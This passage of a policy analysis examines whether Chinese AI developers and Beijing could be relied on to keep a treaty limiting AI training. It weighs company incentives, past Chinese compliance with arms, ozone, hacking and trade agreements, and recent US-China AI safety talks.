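Compensation is worse because it weakens the fine itself. If the state repays three quarters of any fine, the partners need a fine of about 213 to deter the same company. If it repays everything, no fine will work, as the last row of the table shows. The state could compensate the company with a generous contract or free computing time, and outsiders might never connect this with the fine. The partners would then have to penalize Beijing itself for the breach, for instance by restricting chip sales to the whole country.

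The state does reward developers, but the rewards are usually small compared with the cost of a frontier model. Qian found that Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward for registering a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, so a reward of that size could have covered that expense. But a district's bonus would make no difference to MiniMax's current research budget, while a large allocation of scarce chips might.

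The cost of official displeasure can be enormous, as Ant's investors learned, but it deters a company only if officials are likely to find out. In the third situation, if the company thinks there is a one in five chance that Beijing will discover the run, it should count R as 3 rather than 15. The comparison becomes 10 against 9, and the company exceeds the limit. With these numbers, the chance of discovery has to be at least 27 percent for the threat to work.

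"The state" may also be two sets of officials with conflicting aims. Suppose a city offers a reward of 6 while Beijing would impose a cost of 15. If Beijing always finds out, complying costs the company 16 and not complying costs it 21, so it complies. If Beijing finds out only half the time, the expected cost of not complying falls to 13.5, so the company doesn't comply. This gives Beijing another reason to send its own inspectors.

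The state's treatment of developers also changes over time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy as swinging between control and growth, depending on how the leadership sees the country's technology and economy. Officials softened the 2023 chatbot rules at a time of economic weakness and worry about American models. If this pattern holds, Beijing will probably be most lenient with developers when it feels furthest behind, which is also when a larger model would be worth most to them. An agreement signed when Beijing felt confident might therefore be much harder to keep if it later became worried about falling behind.

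The four views of Chinese companies can be read as claims about these terms. People who regard companies as arms of the Party think S and R outweigh everything else. Lin thinks G usually drives the decision, while Pearson and colleagues stress R, which can shape a company's choices even if officials never impose it. The doctrine of comprehensive national security gives the state a reason to raise S, because Beijing counts a company's market gain as a gain in security.

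The model treats a company as a single decision-maker that can value everything in money, but Liang seems to want AGI more than money, and for him G would be large and hard to measure. The model also assumes that the company knows what officials want, but in China it often has to guess, and a cautious founder might act on a preference that nobody in Beijing holds.

### Is the United States different?

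The US government also rewards and punishes companies, so their profits depend partly on policy. In June 2025 it received a golden share in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, and in August it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. It also takes a quarter of the revenue from Nvidia's H200 sales to China.

In mid-2026, The Wire China reported that the Trump administration was discussing taking stakes in OpenAI and other large AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed similar ideas, and supporters on the left, including Senator Bernie Sanders, wanted the public to share in the wealth that AI creates. By contrast, Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's national AI fund is meant to draw DeepSeek closer to Chinese chipmakers. But she warns that a government with a stake in an AI company may hesitate to act against it, including on safety. A treaty partner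 would have the same worry about a breach by an American developer, because Washington would be fining a company it partly owned.

On the public record, American frontier developers have closer military ties than Chinese ones. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million exceeds the $535.5 million in published values of all the Chinese army's AI contracts for 2023 and 2024. The comparison is rough, because the American companies may receive less than the maximum and the Chinese army doesn't publish its secret contracts. Still, if developers were classified by their known defence work, the American companies would be the security-driven ones.

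American companies have also used security arguments for commercial ends. In his 2018 Senate testimony, Mark Zuckerberg warned of a "real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese companies and argued that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes this as a way to head off regulation. If such arguments persuade officials, they change what the government rewards, so companies in both countries can influence their own incentives.

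The US government can also act without a law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. According to the Associated Press, the accord is a promise by the companies to police themselves, and no court can enforce it. A company that ignored it would risk the president's anger, much as a Chinese company that ignored window guidance would risk a regulator's. But the accord's text is public, so journalists and foreign governments can check whether a company has kept to it.

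The clearest difference is what happens when a company refuses the government. In February 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using them, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could also lose it business with defence contractors. Refusing the government could therefore hurt a company's business in America too. But Anthropic explained its refusal in public and sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, although an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation. Anthropic stayed in business, and in September it signed the accord.

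Nothing comparable has happened in China. No developer is known to have gone to court over the chip restrictions or the travel rules. American courts have even helped Chinese companies. An appeals court, for example, ruled for the sensor maker Hesai against the Pentagon. Ant lost its listing within days of Jack Ma's one critical speech. Chinese newspapers answer to the Party, so a company that wanted to resist couldn't count on them to report its side.

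The contrast has limits, because American law can also require a company to hand over data and forbid it to tell anyone, and the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defence orders first. A company that depends on federal contracts may comply without going to court. But an American company can usually ask a judge how far an order goes, which puts a rough ceiling on R, while a Chinese company can't be confident that there is one.

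So the two countries differ only in degree in how they reward AI companies, and by some public measures America rewards them more. They differ much more in companies' power to refuse the government, enough to call it a difference in kind. That difference doesn't always make the United States the better treaty partner. An American developer could go to court to challenge a training limit that Congress had never approved, and might win, leaving the US government unable to keep its commitment. The Chinese government would find it harder to claim that a company's legal challenge had stopped it from complying.

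### What the distinction still predicts

Even if no one can sort Chinese developers into commercial and state ones, considering profit and security motives separately helps to predict which company will cheat, where, and what will stop it.

MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, so the threat of losing foreign markets would probably deter it more than it would deter Zhipu, and the state would have to spend heavily to make up for the loss. DeepSeek's founder may not care much about sales, but he needs chips. Alibaba has a large business outside AI that Beijing could hurt, which makes R unusually high if Beijing wants the limit kept.

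A treaty partner would also want to know which companies the state is likely to protect. Lin suggests judging a company's integration with the state by three things besides its shareholders: how much of its revenue comes from government contracts, whether its key people hold posts in the state or the Party, and whether it offers the state something the state can't get elsewhere. He meant these tests as a guide for American sanctions, but they would also work for estimating S. The last test is probably the most useful, because Beijing has little reason to repay a developer's fine if competitors could replace its model, but a strong reason if the army or the intelligence service relies on that developer alone. It is also the hardest test for outsiders to apply, since such work would be secret.

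The motive for cheating also affects where it happens. A company that cheats for profit will look for somewhere with weak supervision, such as a rented data centre abroad or a city that wants the investment. It eventually has to earn money from the model, and customers, rivals and foreign analysts can then examine what it sells. It could hide the breach for longer by keeping the large model private and selling smaller ones trained with it, but those would still have to be good enough to justify the expense. A project the state ordered for security could stay in a closed facility and never produce anything for the public. Inspectors looking for commercial cheating should therefore watch new products and cloud contracts, while those worried about a state project should watch for chips and electricity going to sites with no apparent customers.

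The remedy depends on which term is too large. If a company exceeds the limit because the market gain outweighs the expected fine, China's partners can raise the fine, improve detection or ask Beijing to make its displeasure clear. If a city is paying for the run, Beijing can stop the payments, while foreign pressure on the company would not remove the cause. If the central government is repaying the company's losses, the partners have to offer Beijing a reason to stop, such as inspections that show the United States is keeping to the same limit.

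## How did earlier agreements with China fare when companies had to comply?

Beijing has promised other countries several times that Chinese companies would stop doing something they profited from. A limit on AI training would be another such promise, and it would hold only if officials meant it and companies obeyed. Nobody has tested such a limit yet, so the best evidence comes from older agreements on weapons exports, an ozone-destroying gas, hacking and trade subsidies.

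### Nuclear and missile exports

China denounced arms-control treaties for years before joining them. Starting in 1992, it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, according to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members with nuclear weapons from helping other states build them.

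In the mid-1980s China gave Pakistan a design for a 25-kiloton warhead and test data, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. A company would hardly give away a warhead design on its own initiative, so this was almost certainly a state decision. Pakistan's rivalry with India, which China had fought in 1962, offers an obvious security motive. The transfer did not break the Non-Proliferation Treaty because China had not yet joined it.

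The sale of ring magnets in the mid-1990s is harder to interpret. A subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation sold about 5,000 of them, worth only about $70,000, to the laboratory that enriched Pakistan's uranium. The magnets help to hold up the fast-spinning rotors of the centrifuges that do the enriching.

American intelligence found out that Pakistan's weapons programme had received help from China, and US law allowed heavy sanctions. The Clinton administration said it had no evidence that the Chinese government had wilfully helped. In May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors, and Washington imposed no sanctions.

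This may have been involuntary defection, in which a company sold parts that its government had promised to withhold. The low price fits that reading, since a junior manager could have approved such an order without asking anyone. It also fits a favour to an ally, since the price would hardly have mattered. The Americans never settled the question in public. They accepted the explanation that let Beijing correct itself, and got a clearer promise in return.

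The United States sanctioned Chinese companies over missile exports in 1991. It lifted the sanctions in 1992 after Beijing promised to respect the limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among exporting countries to limit exports of missiles that can carry a nuclear warhead. The United States imposed sanctions again in 1993 over M-11 missiles for Pakistan, and lifted them in 1994 after another promise.

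Beijing then wrote some of its promises into law. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* lists a circular tightening controls on chemical exports in August 1997, regulations on military exports that October and another decree on chemicals in June 1998. Beijing also issued rules on nuclear exports in 1997 and on missile technology in 2002. Before these rules, officials had controlled such exports largely through internal orders, which companies could misread or ignore and outsiders could not see.

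The agreements seem to have helped. A witness told a congressional commission that major confirmed transfers of nuclear-capable missiles ended after the commitments that began in the mid-1990s (Wisconsin Project, *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"*). State-owned companies also increasingly kept to nuclear norms, though the witness thought their later exports still did harm. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, one of four export-control groups that it had long criticised as cartels. Washington continued to sanction individual Chinese companies.

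Evan Medeiros, a specialist in Chinese foreign policy, credits American diplomacy with a significant and lasting part in this change, according to *Reluctant Restraint*, the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his book. The record of sanctions fits his view, since China made each promise on missiles when Washington had sanctions it could lift. The state owned these exporters outright, yet it needed about ten years, new laws and foreign pressure to make most of them comply.

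### A banned gas over eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. It destroys the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to stop producing it by 2010. China accepted the ban, and a fund paid for by richer countries promised it $150 million to close its CFC factories.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric chemist at an American government laboratory, and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling much more slowly than it should have been. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. They suspected a source in eastern Asia.

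*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced a large part of the rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying chemical, to eastern China. Two measuring stations, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever a plume of pollution passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia showed no such change, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

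To locate the source, the scientists used weather data to simulate how plumes travel and worked out which emissions would produce the measured spikes (Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes the method). They concluded that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. That was 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody could say where the rest of the emissions came from, partly because large areas of the world have no stations close enough to detect them.

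Air samples can show which region a gas came from, but the atmospheric scientists could not confirm which industry was responsible. Journalists at the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. The agency said that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using it, and that it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. Of the four cases, this one has the plainest profit motive, because the illegal gas cut costs and there is no sign that the state gained anything from it.

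Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. Officials could have shut a few plants for show, so measurements from the same two stations were a better check. From these measurements, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) found that eastern China's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes (± 1,000) in 2019, back to the level before 2013.

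The follow-up study also found that emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. Some of the improvement may therefore have started before Montzka's results came out in May 2018, so publicity may not explain all of it. The scientists still thought that timely reporting, followed by action from Chinese industry and government, had probably helped to prevent a serious delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

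Although the factories closed, the insulation already in Chinese buildings will keep emitting gas, because most of the gas stays in the foam and leaks out over decades.

### The hacking pledge of 2015

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage, or "knowingly support" anyone who did. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Washington accepted that governments, including its own, spy for national security, but objected when a government stole designs and passed them to its companies.

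The American security company FireEye checked whether the hacking had fallen by following 72 groups that it believed worked in China or for Chinese interests. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) reported 262 break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016, including 182 on networks in the United States. More than 70 intrusions were under way in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise, but an Obama administration official said the government was still assessing the matter (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.*, 2016).

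The timing makes it hard to credit the pledge with the decline, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye's analysts pointed to several other causes:

- In 2013 FireEye's own investigators had publicly tied years of corporate theft to a unit of the Chinese army.
- In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five army officers with stealing trade secrets.
- Shortly before Xi's visit in September 2015, the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.
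- Xi was centralising the army's hacking units and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends.

If the last explanation is right, soldiers committed some of the earlier theft to make money on the side. The profit motive would then have existed within the state, and Xi would have had his own reasons to stop the theft.

FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, mostly on its customers' networks. The national-security blog emptywheel objected that the company gave no detail about where the decline had happened, and that the numbers might rise as victims discovered old break-ins. Late discoveries matter most for the final months of the count, when the fall looks steepest.

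Some of the hacking continued. From September 2015 to June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group collected files on navigation software, which has both civilian and military uses, from an American technology company. Another broke into a European consulting firm and prepared to remove files about technology used in American military projects. FireEye called such thefts a "gray area" and said it could not classify them without seeing what the thieves did with the data.

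In March 2018 the US trade office found that China still conducted and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to get trade secrets. According to a presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018), these intrusions served China's technological progress, military modernisation and economic development. That December the Justice Department charged two hackers who, it said, worked for a company in Tianjin and with the Ministry of State Security. American officials called the hacking a violation of China's 2015 pledge.

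China had denied such accusations before the pledge. In 2013, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed FireEye's evidence about the army unit as unfounded and unprofessional. The ministry answered the 2018 charges by accusing Washington of fabricating facts, and said the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets. The American evidence is stronger than the denials, but outsiders can't check much of it.

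The case shows that when an agreement forbids a purpose, the same theft can be a violation or not depending on who gets the stolen file. Giving it to a carmaker breaks the pledge, but giving it to the army does not. A Chinese official who believed in comprehensive national security, which treats economic strength as part of security, might sincerely see no violation in either case. The word "knowingly" left another loophole, since a ministry that bought stolen designs from a contractor without asking questions could say it had not known they were stolen.

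An AI agreement that limited only "military" training would have the same problem, because a model that writes software for banks can also look for weaknesses in a power grid's computers. A limit on the size of training runs would apply whatever the developer's purpose.

### When does a company count as the state?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a country put extra duties on imports that a foreign government has subsidised. The money or goods must come from "a government or any public body", or from a private body that the government "entrusts or directs" to provide them. If a state-owned steel mill sells cheap steel to a pipe maker, a duty on the pipes can therefore depend on whether the mill is a public body.

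China accepted these rules when it joined the WTO in 2001. The US Commerce Department later decided that state-owned suppliers and banks were subsidising Chinese makers of steel pipe, woven sacks and off-road tyres, and imposed duties. China complained that Washington had misread the rules. In some earlier cases, Commerce had examined five things:

- who owned the company
- whether officials sat on its board
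- whether the government controlled its activities
- whether it pursued government policies
- whether a statute had created it

This time Commerce asked the suppliers only about ownership. A WTO panel approved this approach, ruling that a public body was any entity that a government controlled.

China appealed and won most of its argument about what counts as a public body in the WTO Appellate Body's *United States* (2011). The appeal judges held that a public body must possess, exercise or be "vested with governmental authority". A law may grant this authority, but an investigator can also show that the company carries out government functions in practice, especially if it has done so steadily for a long time. A majority shareholding does not even prove that the government really controls the company. If there are many formal signs of control and evidence that the government has used it,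 an investigator may infer that the company exercises governmental authority.

The steel and rubber suppliers therefore didn't count as public bodies on the evidence Commerce had collected, but the state-owned banks did. Commerce had shown that the state owned nearly all of the banking sector and chose the banks' chief executives, and that the Party influenced the choice. A Chinese law also required banks to lend "under the guidance of State industrial policies". The judges let the finding about the banks stand, but hinted that they might not have reached it themselves.

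They worried that a looser test would let investigators treat any company with government connections as part of the state, without proving that the government had directed it. They also refused to interpret the rules on the assumption that governments would cheat. Their reading drew on the general law of state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for its own organs and for bodies that its law empowers to exercise public authority. It is also responsible for private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A treaty partner could use this last rule against China if it proved that officials had ordered an illegal training run.

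The United States wants a simpler test of what counts as a public body. In a 2020 report attacking the Appellate Body, the US trade office, USTR, argued that the term covers any entity a government controls such that it can use the entity's resources as its own. Otherwise a government could avoid the rules by setting up companies that are private in form only. USTR's best example is a dispute over Turkish pipes, in which a panel wanted proof that the government had used its control for the particular subsidy. Outsiders have difficulty getting such proof. In January 2020 the European Union and Japan joined the United States in rejecting the 2011 test.

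In a 2019 ruling on another Chinese complaint, two of the three judges kept the test, while the third called it unclear and blamed too much respect for precedent. The ruling rejected China's argument that investigators must show a company was exercising government functions in each transaction. As Japan's trade ministry, METI, explains, the judges looked at the company's core character instead, and held the state responsible for everything a public body does. The United States had meanwhile been blocking the appointment of new judges, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body stopped working, so nobody can now give a final answer.

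The choice of test matters less for AI developers than the long dispute over it suggests. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent would not be public bodies under the American test, let alone the stricter one. Liang Wenfeng casts almost all the votes at DeepSeek, and public bodies hold 18.1 percent of Moonshot AI through funds that others manage.

The two tests would lead to different conclusions about the developers' suppliers. If the state-owned China Mobile rented computing power to Moonshot at half the market price, the discount would count as coming from the state under the American test. Under the 2011 test, a complainant would also have to show that China Mobile was carrying out a government task, perhaps by producing a ministry plan that required it to supply AI companies. The national AI fund would probably be a public body under either test, because the state created it to carry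 out industrial policy. Its money for DeepSeek could therefore be a subsidy, but that would not make DeepSeek part of the state.

If a general legal duty to the state were enough to make a company a public body, every company in China would be one, which is the result the judges wanted to avoid. A complainant might still try to extend the ruling on the banks, because a law required the banks to follow state policy and the National Security Law requires every company to safeguard national security.

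To blame Beijing for a breach by DeepSeek under WTO-style rules, a treaty partner would have to prove that Beijing directed it, and window guidance leaves little evidence. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, Beijing would be responsible either way, but its partners would still have to work out whether to fine DeepSeek or negotiate with Xi.

### How well do these cases fit AI?

| Agreement | Who acted | Likely motive | How others found out | Cost to Beijing of complying | Correction |
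|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and missile exports | State-owned companies | Money and help for Pakistan, hard to separate | American intelligence | Moderate: some income and a useful favour to an ally | About ten years, never complete |
| CFC-11 ban | Foam makers and their suppliers | Profit | Air samples taken in Korea and Japan | Low | About six years after emissions rose, one after publication |
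| Hacking pledge | Army units, contractors, perhaps criminals | Mixed | Security companies, American intelligence | High: a cheap source of technology | A fall within two years; new accusations by 2018 |
| WTO subsidy rules | State-owned suppliers and banks | Industrial policy | Trade investigations | High: a main tool of economic policy | None agreed |

These four cases were chosen partly because they are well documented publicly, so they can't show how often China keeps its agreements. The estimates of what each promise required Beijing to give up are judgements, since Beijing doesn't publish its own.

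The state-owned nuclear and missile exporters took longer to return to compliance than the foam makers, which the state had no reason to protect. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where most developers are private. Beijing would also have far fewer companies to watch, with perhaps a dozen developers near the frontier compared with a whole industry of small foam factories. But Beijing very much wants its AI developers to succeed, and it had no such interest in foam makers that used a banned gas.

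The burden of compliance seems to explain China's record better than company ownership does. Beijing gave up CFC-11 easily under the Montreal Protocol because the foam industry had legal substitutes. Its record is worst on hacking and subsidies, which brought in technology and supported whole industries. A cap on AI training would be similarly hard to keep, so the Montreal Protocol is a better guide to easier obligations, such as reporting a training run or a serious accident.

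An AI agreement would differ most from the Montreal Protocol in how violations could be detected. CFC-11 from a Chinese factory drifts to Korea, where Beijing could not have blocked the measurements. A training run releases nothing that a foreign station can sample. It does need chips and a lot of electricity, and cross-border shipments of advanced chips resemble the shipments of magnets and missiles that American intelligence traced. But tracing chip shipments will reveal less as Chinese developers buy more chips made at home. Verification would then require inspectors inside China or a monitoring system that Beijing accepts in advance.

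The scientists also had an advantage after the enforcement campaign, because the stations that had revealed the problem could confirm that it was over. FireEye's counts were much weaker evidence of improvement, because a security company can't tell a hacker who has stopped from one who has become better at hiding. Similarly, a developer that splits its training runs into small pieces would look much like one that keeps to the limit, so a treaty partner would need a measurement that a developer can't improve simply by hiding better.

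Delay is a more serious problem. Foam makers used the banned gas for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and the missile dispute dragged on for a decade. Such delays were tolerable for the ozone layer, but Chinese developers release new models several times a year, so if partners took five years to discover a breach, many newer models would already be out. Open weights also resemble the leaking foam, because Beijing can shut the developer down but can't recall copies of a model that people abroad have already downloaded. This makes a strong case for notice before a training run starts rather than detection afterwards.

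Pressure worked best when Washington could offer relief as well as threaten. It twice lifted sanctions on missile exporters in return for promises, though the second round was necessary because the first promise failed. With AI, Washington has already restricted advanced chips and put Zhipu on its Entity List, so new threats would add less than they did in 1991, but it has more restrictions to lift. If Chinese developers accepted inspections, the United States could let them buy more chips. But those chips would also make a larger forbidden training run possible, a danger that did not exist when Washington lifted its sanctions on missile companies.

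## What can treaty partners infer from Chinese restraint on AI?

No agreement yet requires a Chinese developer to limit its AI development, so any restraint it shows has another cause, which a treaty partner would want to know. A company that trains small models because it lacks chips will train bigger ones when it gets them, whatever it has promised about safety, while one that fears what a bigger model could do might stop even with plenty of chips.

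### What the developers have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that defined the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Zhipu was the only signatory from mainland China. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek did not sign.

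Zhipu's signature is the closest a Chinese developer has come to promising restraint, but Zhipu missed the Paris deadline for publishing a framework, as did several companies from other countries. It still had not published one at the end of 2025. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether Zhipu has ever respected one, though this doesn't prove that it ignores the risks.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a separate set of commitments. They promised to attack their models in tests (red-teaming), protect their data and be more open about their models. They did not promise to stop at any level of risk. The industry alliance behind the commitments has its secretariat in a think tank of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so a company might have signed mainly to please a ministry it depends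 on.

DeepSeek has done some of this. It added safety tests to the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. By then R1 had been public for eight months, so outsiders could not have used the results to question its release beforehand.

The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which published it in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy. The framework sets "red lines" for dangers that include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory trains models but doesn't depend on selling them, so it would lose less by stopping than Zhipu or MiniMax would.

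### What officials say about losing control

The Chinese government has acknowledged for years that people could lose control of AI. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause serious harm, partly through problems of control. A national standards committee listed this risk in its 2024 AI safety framework and kept it in the 2025 update.

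Xi Jinping raised AI with Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026, saying the two countries should keep it under human control and prevent its misuse, according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). The minister of state security has also called for faster work on a system for managing "AI security risks", the Los Angeles Times reported. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so he may have been worried about a model escaping its developers or a foreign spy stealing one. The second reading is at least as plausible, because he runs the intelligence service.

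Chinese leaders' statements in favor of limits on AI are weak evidence that China would keep them, because a government that planned to break the limits later would make the same statements. They still help Chinese officials who want strict rules and need a quote from Xi to support their case.

### Beijing's answer to a call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, and said a global slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world.

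Beijing replied two days later. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Global Times had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook". As the press reported them, these replies dealt with the chip restrictions and did not address whether developers should train more slowly.

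Treaty partners can infer little from that, because Beijing had no American offer to accept or refuse. Amodei runs a company and could not offer China anything on Washington's behalf. The day after his essay appeared, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

### What the two governments agreed

The current round of talks stems from the Beijing summit of May 2026, where the United States and China agreed to discuss AI safety. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary of the summit mentioned technology competition. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) says that former American officials value the talks partly because Washington can learn about Beijing's advances and weaknesses from them.

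By September each government had its own text. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which lists AI seventh of eight items. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one. The last row of the table compares what the two sides said after the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November.

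| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" | Both leaders agreed to use it |
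| Human control (November) | AI should remain under human control | No major military operation without a human involved |

The September texts hardly differ except in vocabulary. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had accepted Trump's new term.

Neither text defines "incident". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term means a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would not cover, for example, an oversized training run in which nothing went wrong.

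The two governments also want different outcomes from the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the Chinese text came out, Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. Both governments can call the dialogue a success without accepting any limits.

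The Korea Times took the promised November exchange to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Euronews headlined its report on the visit *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed, more specifically, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA. Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will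 Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether human involvement would mean approving a whole operation or confirming every strike. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower and much clearer promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. If a Chinese drone swarm chose its own targets, Washington could accuse Beijing of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, and Beijing could reply that its own account of the understanding never mentioned military systems.

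The understanding would be informative if both sides wrote it down and kept it, because keeping it means giving up some military advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. An army that waits for a person to approve each strike loses some of that speed.

The US and Chinese militaries have started separate talks on crises. Their new working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November but published no specific agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing suspended an earlier military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan. The countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since. A dispute over Taiwan could also stop an AI channel being used, so a lack of messages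 wouldn't show that nothing had happened.

Also in November, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting both international governance of military AI and continued talks about export controls, the Egyptian news site Elbalad reported. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that chip factories need. Beijing therefore raised AI safety and access to chips in the same document, as it had in its reply to Amodei.

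None of this is a limit on training, so for now treaty partners can only watch what Chinese companies do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Five reasons to hold back

A Chinese developer that announces it won't train a larger model this year may lack chips or money, expect trouble with the content rules, have been told by officials to stop, or be worried about the model. What to expect next depends on the reason.

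| Reason | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Too few chips | Its training runs grow soon after it gets more chips |
| Content rules | It has trained the model and sells it abroad or to businesses, but doesn't offer it to the Chinese public |
| Cost | It resumes after raising money, and had also cut projects that posed no danger |
| Official order | Developers with very different budgets and chip supplies stop in the same few weeks |
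| Concern about risk | It names the dangerous ability, goes on building other expensive models, and still holds back after a rival releases a similar one |

The first thing for treaty partners to check is whether a Chinese developer has enough chips, since a shortage can look like restraint. If Tencent's next models arrive late, for instance, Washington's new limits on rented data centres abroad would be a better explanation than caution.

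Part of the chip shortage, though, results from Beijing's own decision, made largely to help Chinese chipmakers. Bessent attributed China's small purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip to "a paucity of orders", but Beijing was still keeping hundreds of thousands of these chips waiting in Hong Kong. A foreign analyst who saw only the resulting smaller models could mistake industrial policy for concern about safety.

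Content rules apply only at release, so a company waiting for registration may already have finished the training run that worries its foreign rivals.

Cost is a plausible reason at Zhipu and MiniMax, which both lose money, but much less plausible at DeepSeek after its second funding round.

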